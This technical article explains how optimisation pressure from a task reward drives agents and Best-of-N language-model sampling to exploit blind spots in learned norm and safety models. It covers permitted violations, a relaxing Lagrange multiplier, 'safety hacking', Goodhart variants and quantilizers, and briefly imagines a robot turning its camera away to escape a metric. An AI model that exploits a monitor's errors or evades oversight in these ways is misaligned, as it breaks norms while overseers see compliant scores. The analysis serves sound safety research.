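# How strong task rewards exploit errors in learned norm models

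## Background: agents with a task reward and a learned norm model

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and learns to act in ways that increase it. In most applications, the reward measures only how well the agent does its task. Designers who also want the agent to follow social, ethical or safety norms can add a second model, which learns from human judgements and estimates whether an action breaks a norm. This model makes mistakes, and an agent with a strong incentive to do its task tends to end up breaking norms in ways that increase its reward and that the model fails to detect. Researchers disagree about how to fix this.

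"Norm" has a broad meaning here. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) distinguishes legal norms such as traffic law, social norms such as queuing, and ethical norms such as fairness in automated decisions. Alcaraz adds that norms vary with culture and situation.

### The agent and its task reward

Take a delivery robot that earns 10 points for each parcel, plus a bonus for speed. The *state* $s$ is the robot's situation at a given moment: its position, its battery level, the people nearby. An *action* $a$ is something it can do there, such as turning left or waiting at the kerb. The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is the policy that training changes. After every action the robot receives a *task reward* $r_t$, a score for the job without regard to norms. The *return* adds these scores up over time,

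$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ has its own symbol, $Q(s,a)$. *Optimisation pressure* means how far training, or a search over candidate actions, moves the robot from its starting behaviour towards high task reward.

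$G$ contains no term for conduct, so a robot that shoves through a bus queue and arrives sooner earns more reward. Rewards like this are common. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated the source code of 25 text adventure games for moral content and followed expert walkthroughs of them. In those walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned reward were immoral.

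### A norm model trained on a comic strip

A *norm model* is a learned classifier, reward or cost function that estimates whether an action or outcome breaks a norm. Its estimate, $\hat c(s,a)$, is a number between 0 (surely fine) and 1 (surely a violation). The *true norm*, $c(s,a)$, is the standard the model is meant to estimate. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they use human labels or a separate evaluator in its place.

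Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, trained classifiers to tell good behaviour from bad using *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip in an American children's magazine. Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well, so the character's name already labels each act. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published from 1995 to 2017, replaced the names with pronouns to hide the labels from the classifiers, and trained on half of the sentences. Their best model was a version of BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. It classified 90.8% of the held-out half correctly, compared with 61.4% before any training on the comic. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, later reached 94% with a larger training share.

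Twenty human readers given the same task matched the comic's labels only 81.8% of the time, less often than the classifier did. The labels used as the true norm reflect the magazine's judgment, which readers do not always share.

Frazier and colleagues also ran a harder test on two collections of a different kind of text: plot points from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for fiction writers, and fan-site summaries of science-fiction films and series. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) mistakenly cites accuracies of 83% and 85% on these collections for "zero-shot" transfer, meaning with no training on the new text. In the original tables, the best zero-shot scores are 74.1% on *Plotto* and 73.1% on science fiction. The science-fiction score comes from XLNet, a different language model; BERT scored 65.0% there. Scores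 reached 83.8% and 87.4% only after further training on labelled examples from each collection. The conference version of *Learning Norms from Stories* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2020) gives the same numbers.

Even the 74.1% accuracy on *Plotto* overstates how well the model performs. The other statistics for *Plotto* imply that about a quarter of the test items belong to the smaller class, so a program that always chose the larger class would also score about 74%. The classifier's answers do correlate with the labels, so they carry some information, but you couldn't tell that from the accuracy alone.

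The test sets also leave out the difficult cases. Five people labelled each *Plotto* item, and the researchers discarded any item with more than one dissenting vote, which cut 900 plot points to 555. For science fiction, they discarded any event with even one dissenting vote, which cut 800 events to 445. The accuracies therefore measure performance only on acts that people nearly all agree about. The classifier also reads one sentence at a time, without the events that came before it. Some acts are also both good and bad. The 2025 paper gives the example of a boy who has broken his father's camera and apologises for it, which its model has difficulty classifying.

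### Two kinds of error, and unfamiliar inputs

A norm model's accuracy combines two kinds of error that have very different consequences. A *permitted violation* is an action that breaks the true norm but that the model accepts. A *false alarm* is an acceptable action that the model flags. The *permitted set* is all the actions the model accepts, rightly or wrongly.

Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error separately. Frazier and colleagues label Gallant's sentences as positive, so precision is the share of accepted sentences that deserved acceptance, and recall is the share of good conduct that the model accepted. On the comic, precision was 93.1% and recall was 88.5%. In a test set of about 690 sentences, this means the model accepted roughly 23 of Goofus's misdeeds and flagged roughly 41 of Gallant's good deeds. On *Plotto*, by the same convention, zero-shot precision was 49.4%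 and overall accuracy was 74%, so about half of the plot points that the model accepted were violations.

Designers notice false alarms more easily than missed violations. A robot that refuses harmless routes delivers fewer parcels, and somebody complains. When the norm model permits a violation, the robot appears to perform well on both the task reward and the norm score.

Many norm models output a probability, and then it matters whether the probability is honest. A model is *calibrated* if, among the acts to which it gives a 10% chance of being violations, about 10% really are. Calibration is an average too, taken over some population of inputs, and it need not survive a change of population. Inputs unlike the training data are *off-distribution*, and the comic-strip classifier behaves oddly on them. Al Nahian and colleagues applied it in their 2021 paper to actions from three small text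 games, as crowd workers had described them. These are some of the average scores:

| Action | Score for "normative" | Score for "non-normative" |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

Annoying one's teammates comes out almost as well as helping them, and walking south comes out worse than shooting people.

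### Ways to combine the two signals

The simplest combination is a **weighted sum**. The agent learns from

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,\hat c(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how many points of task reward one unit of estimated violation costs. Choosing $\lambda$ is awkward. The two signals may have different scales, and Al Nahian and colleagues warn in the 2021 paper that a compromise between them can produce an agent that neither behaves well nor finishes its task. They also tried multiplying the task reward by the norm score. That removes $\lambda$, but it has an odd side effect: where an action earns no task reward, the product is zero however bad the action is.

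A **thresholded penalty** ignores small estimates and charges a fixed price $p$ once the estimate passes a threshold $\tau$:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - p\cdot \mathbf 1[\hat c(s,a) > \tau].$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

An **expected-cost constraint** sets a limit on the expected cost of norm violations instead of subtracting a penalty for them from the task reward. The best-known version for language models is the objective in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward function fitted to people's preferences. Here the state is a prompt $x$ and the action is a whole response $y$. A reward model $R(y,x)$ scores helpfulness and serves as the task reward, while a cost model $C(y,x)$ scores harm and serves as the norm model.

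Annotators first mark each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" requires that it pose no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compare two responses to the same prompt, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The cost model learns from the harm comparisons and the safety marks together, by minimising

$$-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(C(y_w)-C(y_l))\big]-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(s_w C(y_w))+\log\sigma(s_l C(y_l))\big].$$

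Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response of the pair, $y_l$ is the less harmful one, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one. The comparison term ranks responses by harm. The terms with $s$ fix the zero point, so that a positive cost means harmful and a negative cost means harmless.

Ideally every response would satisfy $C(y,x)\le 0$. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain why practice falls short of this: the condition covers every possible response, and neural networks are hard to train under it. Dai and colleagues settle for a condition on the average,

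$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E[R(y,x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[C(y,x)]+d\le 0,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the language model and $d$ for a safety margin. (*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) has the same constraint as $\mathbb E[c]\le d$, which reverses the sign of $d$.) To solve it they introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ and alternate between two updates of

$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \big[-\mathbb E[R]+\lambda\,(\mathbb E[C]+d)\big].$$

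One update changes the language model to raise $R-\lambda C$. The other raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under budget. The method therefore optimizes a weighted sum and adjusts the weight during training. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe the multiplier $\lambda$ as a shadow price for harm and prove, for a closely related problem, that a higher $\lambda$ never increases the expected cost.

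They also call the constraint soft, as it limits only the average cost. For example, nine responses with a cost of $-1$ and one with a cost of $+8$ average $-0.1$, which satisfies the constraint when $d=0$, even though the cost model has correctly marked the tenth response as very harmful. The multiplier also responds only to harm that the cost model detects, so a violation that the cost model permits leaves the multiplier unchanged or lowers it.

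A **hard filter** allows no trade at all. The agent picks the best action for the task among those that the norm model accepts:

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a:\ \hat c(s,a)\le\tau} Q(s,a).$$

The condition that Dai and colleagues started from, before they relaxed it, has this form.

With a **lexicographic order**, compliance comes first and task reward only breaks ties. Because a learned score almost never produces exact ties, a usable version needs a tolerance $\delta$:

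$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A_\delta(s)}Q(s,a),\qquad A_\delta(s)=\{a:\hat c(s,a)\le \min_{a'}\hat c(s,a')+\delta\}.$$

Alcaraz describes an agent by Neufeld that puts compliance with norms before reward. Alcaraz's own system uses a symbolic reasoner, rather than a learned classifier, to decide whether a norm applies.

The last option, **policy shaping**, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns from task reward only, and the norm model changes which action it then chooses. In the 2021 version by Al Nahian and colleagues, the agent's network gives each available action a raw score $L_a$, and the classifier rescales it before the agent draws an action:

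$$L'_a = L_a\times(L_{\text{norm}}-L_{\neg\text{norm}}),$$

where the bracket is the classifier's raw score for "normative" minus its raw score for "non-normative". Raw scores can be negative, and for an action with a negative $L_a$ the formula works backwards: disapproval raises the action's chances. Subtraction avoids this. The agent can take the action with the highest $Q(s,a)-\kappa\,\mathbf 1[\hat c(s,a)>\tau]$, where $\kappa$ is a fixed deduction. That resembles the thresholded penalty, except that $Q$ comes from task reward alone and the deduction never enters what the agent learns. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise pair a moral classifier with standard Q-learning, a method that estimates $Q(s,a)$ from experience.

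### Permitted and penalised violations

Suppose the delivery robot can reach a door by following the pavement, pushing through the bus queue, or cutting across a private garden. The norm model learned from street scenes and barely distinguishes the garden path from any other path. The last two columns give the weighted sum for a low and a higher value of $\lambda$.

| Route | Task reward | Norm model $\hat c$ | True norm $c$ | $r-3\hat c$ | $r-10\hat c$ |
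|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 10 | 0.02 | 0 | 9.94 | 9.80 |
| Bus queue | 16 | 0.90 | 1 | **13.30** | 7.00 |
| Garden | 13 | 0.05 | 1 | 12.85 | **12.50** |

At $\lambda=3$ the robot commits a *penalised violation* by pushing through the queue. The norm model correctly penalises this, but the reward outweighs the penalty. At $\lambda=10$ pushing through is no longer worth the penalty, so the robot commits a *permitted violation* by crossing the garden, which the norm model wrongly accepts.

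The two problems need different fixes. A higher penalty weight $\lambda$, or a hard filter at $\tau=0.5$, stops the queue-pushing but leaves the garden as the highest-scoring route. For the penalty alone to make the pavement score higher than the garden, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 100. At $\lambda=100$, a harmless delivery with an estimate of 0.15 already incurs a penalty of 15 points, more than the parcel earns. If the norm model had given the garden an estimate of 0.01, below the pavement's, no value of $\lambda$ would be high enough, and a strict lexicographic order would also choose the garden.

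If we replace the norm model with an *oracle*, a norm signal taken from ground-truth labels, and keep $\lambda=3$, the garden drops to 10 points, the same as the pavement. The queue still scores 13 and the robot still pushes through it, because even a perfect norm model doesn't correct a penalty weight that is too low. An experiment that reports only the total number of violations therefore doesn't show whether the norm model or the penalty weight caused them.

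### Where to intervene

The known remedy for violations that the norm model penalises is to raise the penalty or forbid the act outright. There are four competing views on how to handle violations that the model permits.

- Limit how far training or search may move the agent from its starting behaviour, so that it seldom reaches the places where the norm model is wrong.
- Treat an uncertain judgement as a violation, an attitude known as *pessimism*, so that the agent gains nothing from acts that the norm model cannot judge.
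- Let the agent find the errors, have people label what it found, and retrain the norm model on those cases.
- Keep the norm model out of training altogether and use it only when the agent chooses an action, so that the agent never learns from the model's mistakes.

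## How a strong task reward turns rare errors into frequent violations

All four views start from the same account of why violations that the norm model permits become common. This happens even if the model wrongly accepts only one violation in fifty, provided that the agent has many violations to choose from and earns more reward from them than from behaving well.

### Search over variants

The garden in the delivery example was a single route, but a real robot has many versions of it: other gardens, other gaps in the hedge, other times of day. Suppose there are 100 versions, all of which break the true norm and all of which earn more than the pavement. Suppose also that the norm model wrongly accepts each version with probability 0.02, independently of the others. It rejects all 100 with probability $0.98^{100}\approx 0.13$, so at least one version passes with probability

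$$1-(1-0.02)^{100}\approx 0.87 .$$

A robot that tries every version and keeps the one with the highest reward will settle on a version that passed the norm model. The norm model misjudges only 2% of single violations, but the trained robot has an 87% chance of ending up crossing gardens every day. With 35 versions the chance is about 50%, and with 228 it is 99%.

The independence assumption probably overstates the risk. Norm models tend to give similar inputs similar scores, so 100 versions of a path across the same lawn may all pass or all fail together. If they fall into ten groups and every version in a group gets the same verdict, the chance that at least one wrongly passes drops to $1-0.98^{10}\approx 0.18$. But similarity also helps the agent, because where one version passes, its neighbours probably pass too. A robot that can't repeat its movements exactly can therefore find the error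 once by chance and keep exploiting it.

### What each formula leaves open

Once a large penalty, a hard filter or a lexicographic order has stopped the penalised violations, the agent still maximises task reward over the permitted set. Let $A$ stand for the acceptable actions in the permitted set and $B$ for the permitted violations. With a hard filter, the agent commits a violation whenever

$$\max_{a\in B}Q(s,a) > \max_{a\in A}Q(s,a).$$

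The norm model determines which actions belong to $A$ and $B$ and has no further influence. A thresholded penalty large enough to deter every flagged action leads to the same result, because the penalty is zero below the threshold.

False alarms therefore do harm beyond the lost parcels. A false alarm removes an acceptable action from $A$. If that was the most profitable acceptable action, a permitted violation that was less profitable may now be the most profitable action left. A stricter threshold $\tau$ removes actions from both sets, so it makes the agent safer only if it removes the profitable violations before the profitable acceptable actions.

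The weighted sum and the lexicographic order still distinguish somewhat between permitted actions, because they use the estimate itself, not just a yes or no. In the delivery table, the pavement had an estimate of 0.02 and the garden 0.05. A lexicographic order with a tolerance of 0.01 keeps the robot on the pavement, while a tolerance of 0.05 lets it into the garden. This protection depends on a gap of 0.03 between two low estimates, and gaps that small may mean very little. The comic-strip classifier scored helping one's teammates only 0.018 higher than annoying them.

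### A multiplier that relaxes

The expected-cost constraint has a further weakness, because its multiplier $\lambda$ responds only to the violations that the norm model detects. With $d$ now standing for the limit on the average estimated cost, the usual update after each round is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(\text{average }\hat c - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) describes the intended behaviour: $\lambda$ grows early in training, while the agent still breaks the constraint, and it settles at the desired trade-off between reward and cost. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) treats the update as a feedback controller whose input is an estimate of the cost.

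If the delivery robot has a limit of $d=0.1$ and hasn't found the garden yet, $\lambda$ rises to about 6.8, where the pavement and the bus queue are equally attractive. The robot then pushes through the queue on about 9% of deliveries, which brings the average estimate to exactly 0.1.

The robot then discovers the garden. At $\lambda=6.8$, the garden is worth 12.7 points after the penalty and the other two routes 9.9, so the robot switches to the garden entirely. The average estimate falls to 0.05, which is under the limit, so $\lambda$ starts to fall. It stops at about 3.5, where the queue and the garden are worth the same. The robot now crosses the garden on 94% of deliveries and pushes through the queue on the other 6%. Every delivery breaks the true norm, but the average estimate is exactly at the limit and the penalty for an estimated violation has roughly halved.

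*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) compares a multiplier $\lambda$ that follows predicted cost with one that follows measured cost. The agents learned to fight eight-against-eight marine battles in StarCraft, mostly inside a learned simulator that also predicts casualties. The casualty limit was zero. After 100,000 steps in the real game, $\lambda$ had reached 0.22 with predicted cost and 0.54 with measured cost. The average cost of a battle, which is mainly the number of marines lost, was 2.49 with predicted cost and 2.05 with measured cost. The win rate was 95% in both cases.

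This is weak evidence for the relaxing multiplier. Each setting had only three runs, and the spreads in cost overlap. Real costs can't fall below a limit of zero, so the experiment shows a multiplier that rose too slowly, not one that fell. The simulator also under-predicted the real cost by about a third on this task, but this seems to come mostly from wrong predictions of how a battle would continue rather than from a blind norm model. The part that predicts casualties was nearly unbiased on recorded battles.

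Shmueli and Shperberg's method adjusts $\lambda$ based on measured violations, but this does not fix the problem if the cost model predicts no cost for an unsafe action. In their example, an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0 or an unsafe action with a reward of 1. The unsafe action has a true cost of 1, but it never occurred in the cost model's data, and the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The agent takes the unsafe action, the measured cost exceeds the limit, and $\lambda$ keeps rising. But $\lambda$ multiplies a predicted cost of 0, so the agent's choice never changes.

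For social norms, a direct measure of violations is often unavailable. A game counts dead marines automatically, but people have to label breaches of the true norm before they can be counted.

### Training moves the agent to unfamiliar states

The calculation with 100 garden routes kept the norm model's error rate fixed at 2%. In reinforcement learning the error rate changes during training, because the agent's policy determines which situations it meets. For a policy $\pi$, the frequency of permitted violations is

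$$V(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\big[c(s,a)=1 \text{ and } \hat c(s,a)\le\tau\big],$$

where $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. A test set gives the same sum with the test data's frequencies in place of $d_\pi$. Training on task reward changes $d_\pi$, and it tends to raise it where the reward is high. An error that accounts for one test item in a thousand can come to account for most of what the agent does.

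The agent may also reach states unlike those in the norm model's training data, where the model's estimates are extrapolations. Violations that increase the task reward may often occur in such states, because when most people comply with a norm, recordings of ordinary behaviour contain few examples of these violations. For example, street scenes rarely show anyone cutting through a private garden with a parcel.

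*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) gives a simple example of such extrapolation. In a navigation task on a flat plane, the comparison methods learned a reward model that rewarded moving up and to the right, even past the goal region, so an agent that maximises this reward keeps going. This model judged task success rather than norms, but a norm model can extrapolate in the same way.

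How far $d_\pi$ moves depends on the strength of the task reward, and a simplified model shows how abruptly it can move. Suppose the trained agent chooses each kind of behaviour with probability proportional to its original frequency times $e^{kr}$, where $r$ is the reward for that behaviour and $k$ is how strongly reward steers the agent. Suppose also that permitted violations made up 0.1% of the agent's behaviour before training and earn 3 points more than any other behaviour, which is the garden's advantage over the pavement.

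| Strength $k$ | Share of permitted violations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 99% |

The norm model is the same in every row. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling $k$. A designer who tested the agent at $k=1$ would find violations in 2% of its behaviour and might reasonably expect perhaps 4% or 6% with a somewhat stronger incentive.

### Safety hacking

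Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, worked out the mechanism exactly for a simpler procedure than reinforcement learning. A generator, such as a language model, draws $N$ candidate outputs from its *reference policy*, which is its behaviour before any optimisation. A safety model discards the candidates it scores as unsafe, and a reward model scores the rest. The procedure returns the candidate with the highest reward, or nothing if none remain. Without the safety model, this is *Best-of-N*, a common method. The number $N$ measures the optimisation pressure. At $N=1$ the reward has no influence, and at larger $N$ the procedure uses it to select from more candidates.

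Wachi and colleagues define *safety hacking* as returning an output that passes the learned safety model but violates the true safety criterion. Returning nothing doesn't count. They separate two causes. *Contamination* is the presence of violations among the outputs that pass, which depends only on the safety model's errors and on what the reference policy produces. *Amplification* is the extra probability those violations gain when the reward model chooses among the outputs that passed.

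Amplification depends on how the outputs score at the top of the range. Let $A$ now be the acceptable outputs in the permitted set, $B$ the permitted violations, and $\hat r(y)$ the learned reward of output $y$. For a bar at height $t$, define

$$\Psi_A(t)=\Pr[\,y\in A,\ \hat r(y)>t\,],\qquad \Psi_B(t)=\Pr[\,y\in B,\ \hat r(y)>t\,],$$

where $y$ is a single draw from the reference policy. These are the *joint reward tails*. Each one combines how often the reference policy produces that kind of output with how often such an output scores above the bar. A rare kind of output can still have the larger joint tail at a high bar, if its scores spread more widely.

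For any two bars $t$ and $s$, the probability of safety hacking is at least

$$(1-\Psi_A(t))^N-(1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t))^N$$

and at most

$$1-(1-\Psi_B(s))^N+(1-\Psi_A(s)-\Psi_B(s))^N .$$

For the lower bound, suppose that no acceptable candidate clears the bar at $t$ and at least one permitted violation does. Then a violation has the highest score, so the procedure returns it. The term $(1-\Psi_A(t))^N$ is the probability that no acceptable candidate clears the bar in $N$ draws. Subtracting the other term removes the cases in which no violation clears it either. For the upper bound, suppose that at least one acceptable candidate clears the bar at $s$ and no violation does. Then an acceptable candidate must win, so the probability of safety hacking is at most one minus the probability of this event. Anyone using the bounds can choose $t$ and $s$ to make them as tight as possible.

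For example, if the bar is the highest score any acceptable output can reach, then $\Psi_A=0$ and the lower bound becomes $1-(1-\Psi_B)^N$. If one draw in a hundred is a permitted violation that scores above this bar, the probability of safety hacking is at least 0.63 at $N=100$ and 0.99 at $N=500$. This is the same formula as in the garden routes example, with 0.01 in place of 0.02.

### When a violation becomes certain

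Usually some acceptable outputs clear the bar as well. With $\Psi_A=0.001$ and $\Psi_B=0.01$, the lower bound is 0.57 at $N=100$ and 0.60 at $N=500$, but it drops to 0.37 at $N=1{,}000$ because an acceptable candidate has probably cleared the bar too. If the bar stays fixed, the lower bound falls toward zero as $N$ grows, so the argument for large $N$ needs a bar that rises with $N$.

The expected number of acceptable candidates above a bar is $N\Psi_A(t)$, and the expected number of permitted violations above it is $N\Psi_B(t)$. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking tends to 1 if there are bars $t_N$, one for each $N$, such that

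$$N\Psi_A(t_N)\to 0\quad\text{and}\quad N\Psi_B(t_N)\to\infty .$$

That is, one can keep raising the bar so that eventually no acceptable candidate is likely to clear it, while more and more violations do. The positive term in the lower bound then goes to 1, and the subtracted term goes to 0. If the condition holds for only a fraction $\rho$ of prompts, the overall rate of safety hacking in the limit is still at least $\rho$.

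The condition holds, for example, when the true rewards are bounded and the reward model's errors are roughly bell-shaped, with a wider spread on permitted violations than on acceptable outputs. The wider spread eventually produces a higher top score, however much better the acceptable outputs really are. If the two tails remain comparable, the theorem gives no certainty, and the limit depends on their finer details.

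None of these bounds depends on the true reward, so they apply both when the reward model overrates violations and when violations really do bring more reward, as in the garden example.

Good average accuracy doesn't rule the problem out either. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with only two possible outputs, one acceptable and one a violation, both of which pass the safety model. The acceptable output has probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the reward model correctly gives it a reward of 0. The violation has probability $\varepsilon$ and barely passes the safety model, and the reward model overestimates its reward by $\xi$. The procedure returns the violation whenever it appears among the $N$ candidates, which happens with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$.

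With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, $\xi=0.1$, and a passing mark of 0.8 on a safety scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square error is 0.008 for the safety model and 0.001 for the reward model. Both models would look excellent in an evaluation of average error, yet about 30,000 draws are enough to make the violation 95% likely. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, both average errors go to zero, but a number of draws proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ still makes the violation nearly certain.

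A more accurate safety model still helps. When $N\varepsilon$ is small, the probability of a violation is close to $N\varepsilon$, so at a fixed $N$ it falls in proportion to the error rate. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $N=256$, the violation appears only 2.5% of the time. The result assumes that the search budget grows as fast as the error rate shrinks and that the violation outranks every other option.

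### A toy problem with one bad output in a hundred

Wachi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simulation of three classes of candidates. The table converts their safety scores to estimates of violation, so the norm model accepts any candidate with an estimate of 0.2 or less. The last column is the standard deviation of the error in the learned reward.

| Class | Share of draws | True norm | Estimate $\hat c$ | True reward | Spread of reward error |
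|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39% | acceptable | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 1% | violation | 0.10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 60% | violation | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

At $N=1$, class B makes up 0.023 of the returned outputs, close to its 1-in-40 share of the permitted set. At $N=8{,}192$, it makes up 0.9996. The mean true reward falls over the same range from about 0.786 to 0.200, the reward of class B. Choosing at random among the permitted candidates keeps class B's rate near its starting value at every $N$, so the rise comes from selecting by reward, not from drawing more candidates.

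A rough calculation shows why the draw with the highest learned score tends to come from the rare class, B. Among 8,192 draws, about 3,200 come from class A and 82 from class B. Learned scores in class A are normally distributed with mean 0.8 and spread 0.2, so the best of 3,200 is typically about 1.5. Scores in class B are also normal, with mean 0.2 and spread 1.0, so the best of 82 is typically about 2.6.

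In control runs without class B, the rate was zero at every $N$, as it must be. Reducing the spread for class B to 0.2, the same as for class A, brought the rate to zero by $N=32$. At $N=8{,}192$, a spread of 0.6 gave a rate of 0.697.

In the control with equal spreads, more search made the outputs *safer*, because the acceptable class had better scores and a larger sample strengthened that advantage. Whether a larger $N$ helps or hurts depends on which class has the heavier reward tail, and the same paper's experiments with language models include both cases. The toy problem shows that the mechanism works as the theorem predicts when the reward error is five times as wide for violations as for acceptable outputs. It doesn't show how often real reward models have that property.

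### From independent samples to learning agents

The theorems cover $N$ independent candidates that pass through the filter once. A candidate may be a whole sequence of actions, such as a complete delivery run, as long as a fixed policy generates it. The theorems don't cover procedures in which earlier scores influence later candidates, such as tree search, self-refinement, and reinforcement learning, where the policy changes after each batch of experience. The same paper's bound for selection that stays close to the reference policy holds for every $N$, but only relative to the contamination already present.

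Wachi and colleagues suggest that adaptive procedures may amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does, but note that their results don't establish this. The suggestion is plausible because a thousand independent draws will almost never contain a one-in-a-billion output, whereas training can approach such an output in steps if each step earns slightly more than the last. But training can also miss violations that independent sampling would find. If the robot can reach the garden only by a route that the norm model penalises, or by one that earns nothing for a long time, it may never get there and instead keep to the pavement.

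### Relation to Goodhart's law

Failures of this kind are known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four variants. In its basic model, a regulator can't observe the true goal $G(s)$ of a state $s$, so it relies on a metric $M(s)$ and permits every state in which $M(s)$ reaches a threshold. This rule is a hard filter, and the states it allows form a permitted set.

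*Regressional* Goodhart arises because the metric equals the goal plus noise. Selecting for a high metric also selects for positive noise, so some states pass that shouldn't. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact metric. It accounts for contamination but is fairly mild on its own, since in their model a stricter threshold still raises the expected value of the true goal.

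*Extremal* Goodhart corresponds to the move into unfamiliar states. Selection pushes the system out of the region where the relationship between metric and goal held. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the relationship can fail there. The learned relationship may be a simplification that was adequate only in the observed region, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change at some boundary, just as, above a certain layer of the atmosphere, wind speed stops following its usual relation to height. *Embedded Agency* (2019) stresses that these failures often come suddenly and with little warning.

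In *causal* Goodhart, someone intervenes on the metric or its causes in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. For example, a teacher can change the grades on the register without the pupils learning anything. A delivery robot would do something similar if it turned its camera away from the people it was pushing past.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own, and it contains the closest match to the subject here. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who adds the metric to an agent's existing goal as an incentive,

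$$G_{\text{new}} = G_{\text{old}} + M,$$

after which the agent's own optimisation brings about the regressional or extremal failure. They call this a non-causal cobra effect, after the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. With task reward as the old goal and $-\lambda\hat c$ as the metric, the equation is the weighted sum. If the agent tampers with the causes of the metric instead, as with the camera, they call it a normal cobra effect.

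*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant doesn't resemble what Goodhart's original law was about. The categories also don't quite fit norm models. In the textbook cases, someone optimizes the metric itself to extreme values. Here most of the pressure comes from a separate signal, the task reward, and the norm score only has to be good enough to pass. The garden's estimate of 0.05 is ordinary, so a monitor that looked for suspiciously good norm scores would not flag it.

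*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome of optimising a metric depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the metric and the goal. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Long tails make the strong form more likely. In the toy problem, the learned reward falls under the strong law, since the true reward drops by three quarters as $N$ grows. Optimisation can also do harm when a norm model acts as a filter, even though the model makes the same modest misjudgement on class B every time, because the long tail is in the reward.

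## First view: limit how far the agent is optimised

A long tail in the reward does harm only if the agent reaches it. The first view is that designers should limit how far the agent may move from its reference policy, and leave the reward and the norm model unchanged.

Nobody can list a norm model's errors in advance, because a designer who knew of one, such as accepting garden paths, would already have corrected it. But before any training on task reward, people can label a sample of the reference policy's outputs that the norm model permits and count the violations. If they find none in 3,000, the true share of violations among permitted outputs is below 0.1% with about 95% confidence. Limiting how far the trained agent's probabilities may shift from the reference policy's turns that figure into a cap on how often the agent commits such violations. The cap holds whichever errors the norm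 model makes and however much reward they bring.

### Four limits on the same agent

Suppose that 1% of the outputs that the norm model accepts from the reference policy are violations. In the worst case, every violation earns more task reward than every acceptable output. How large a share of the accepted outputs can violations become as the agent is optimised?

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the reference distribution, instead of taking the best one. With $q=0.1$, each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as in the reference distribution, and every other action gets probability zero. Even if all the violations are in the top tenth, their share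 rises only from 1% to $0.01/0.1=10\%$. The expected amount of any hidden harm also rises at most tenfold, so the guarantee covers severity as well as frequency. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

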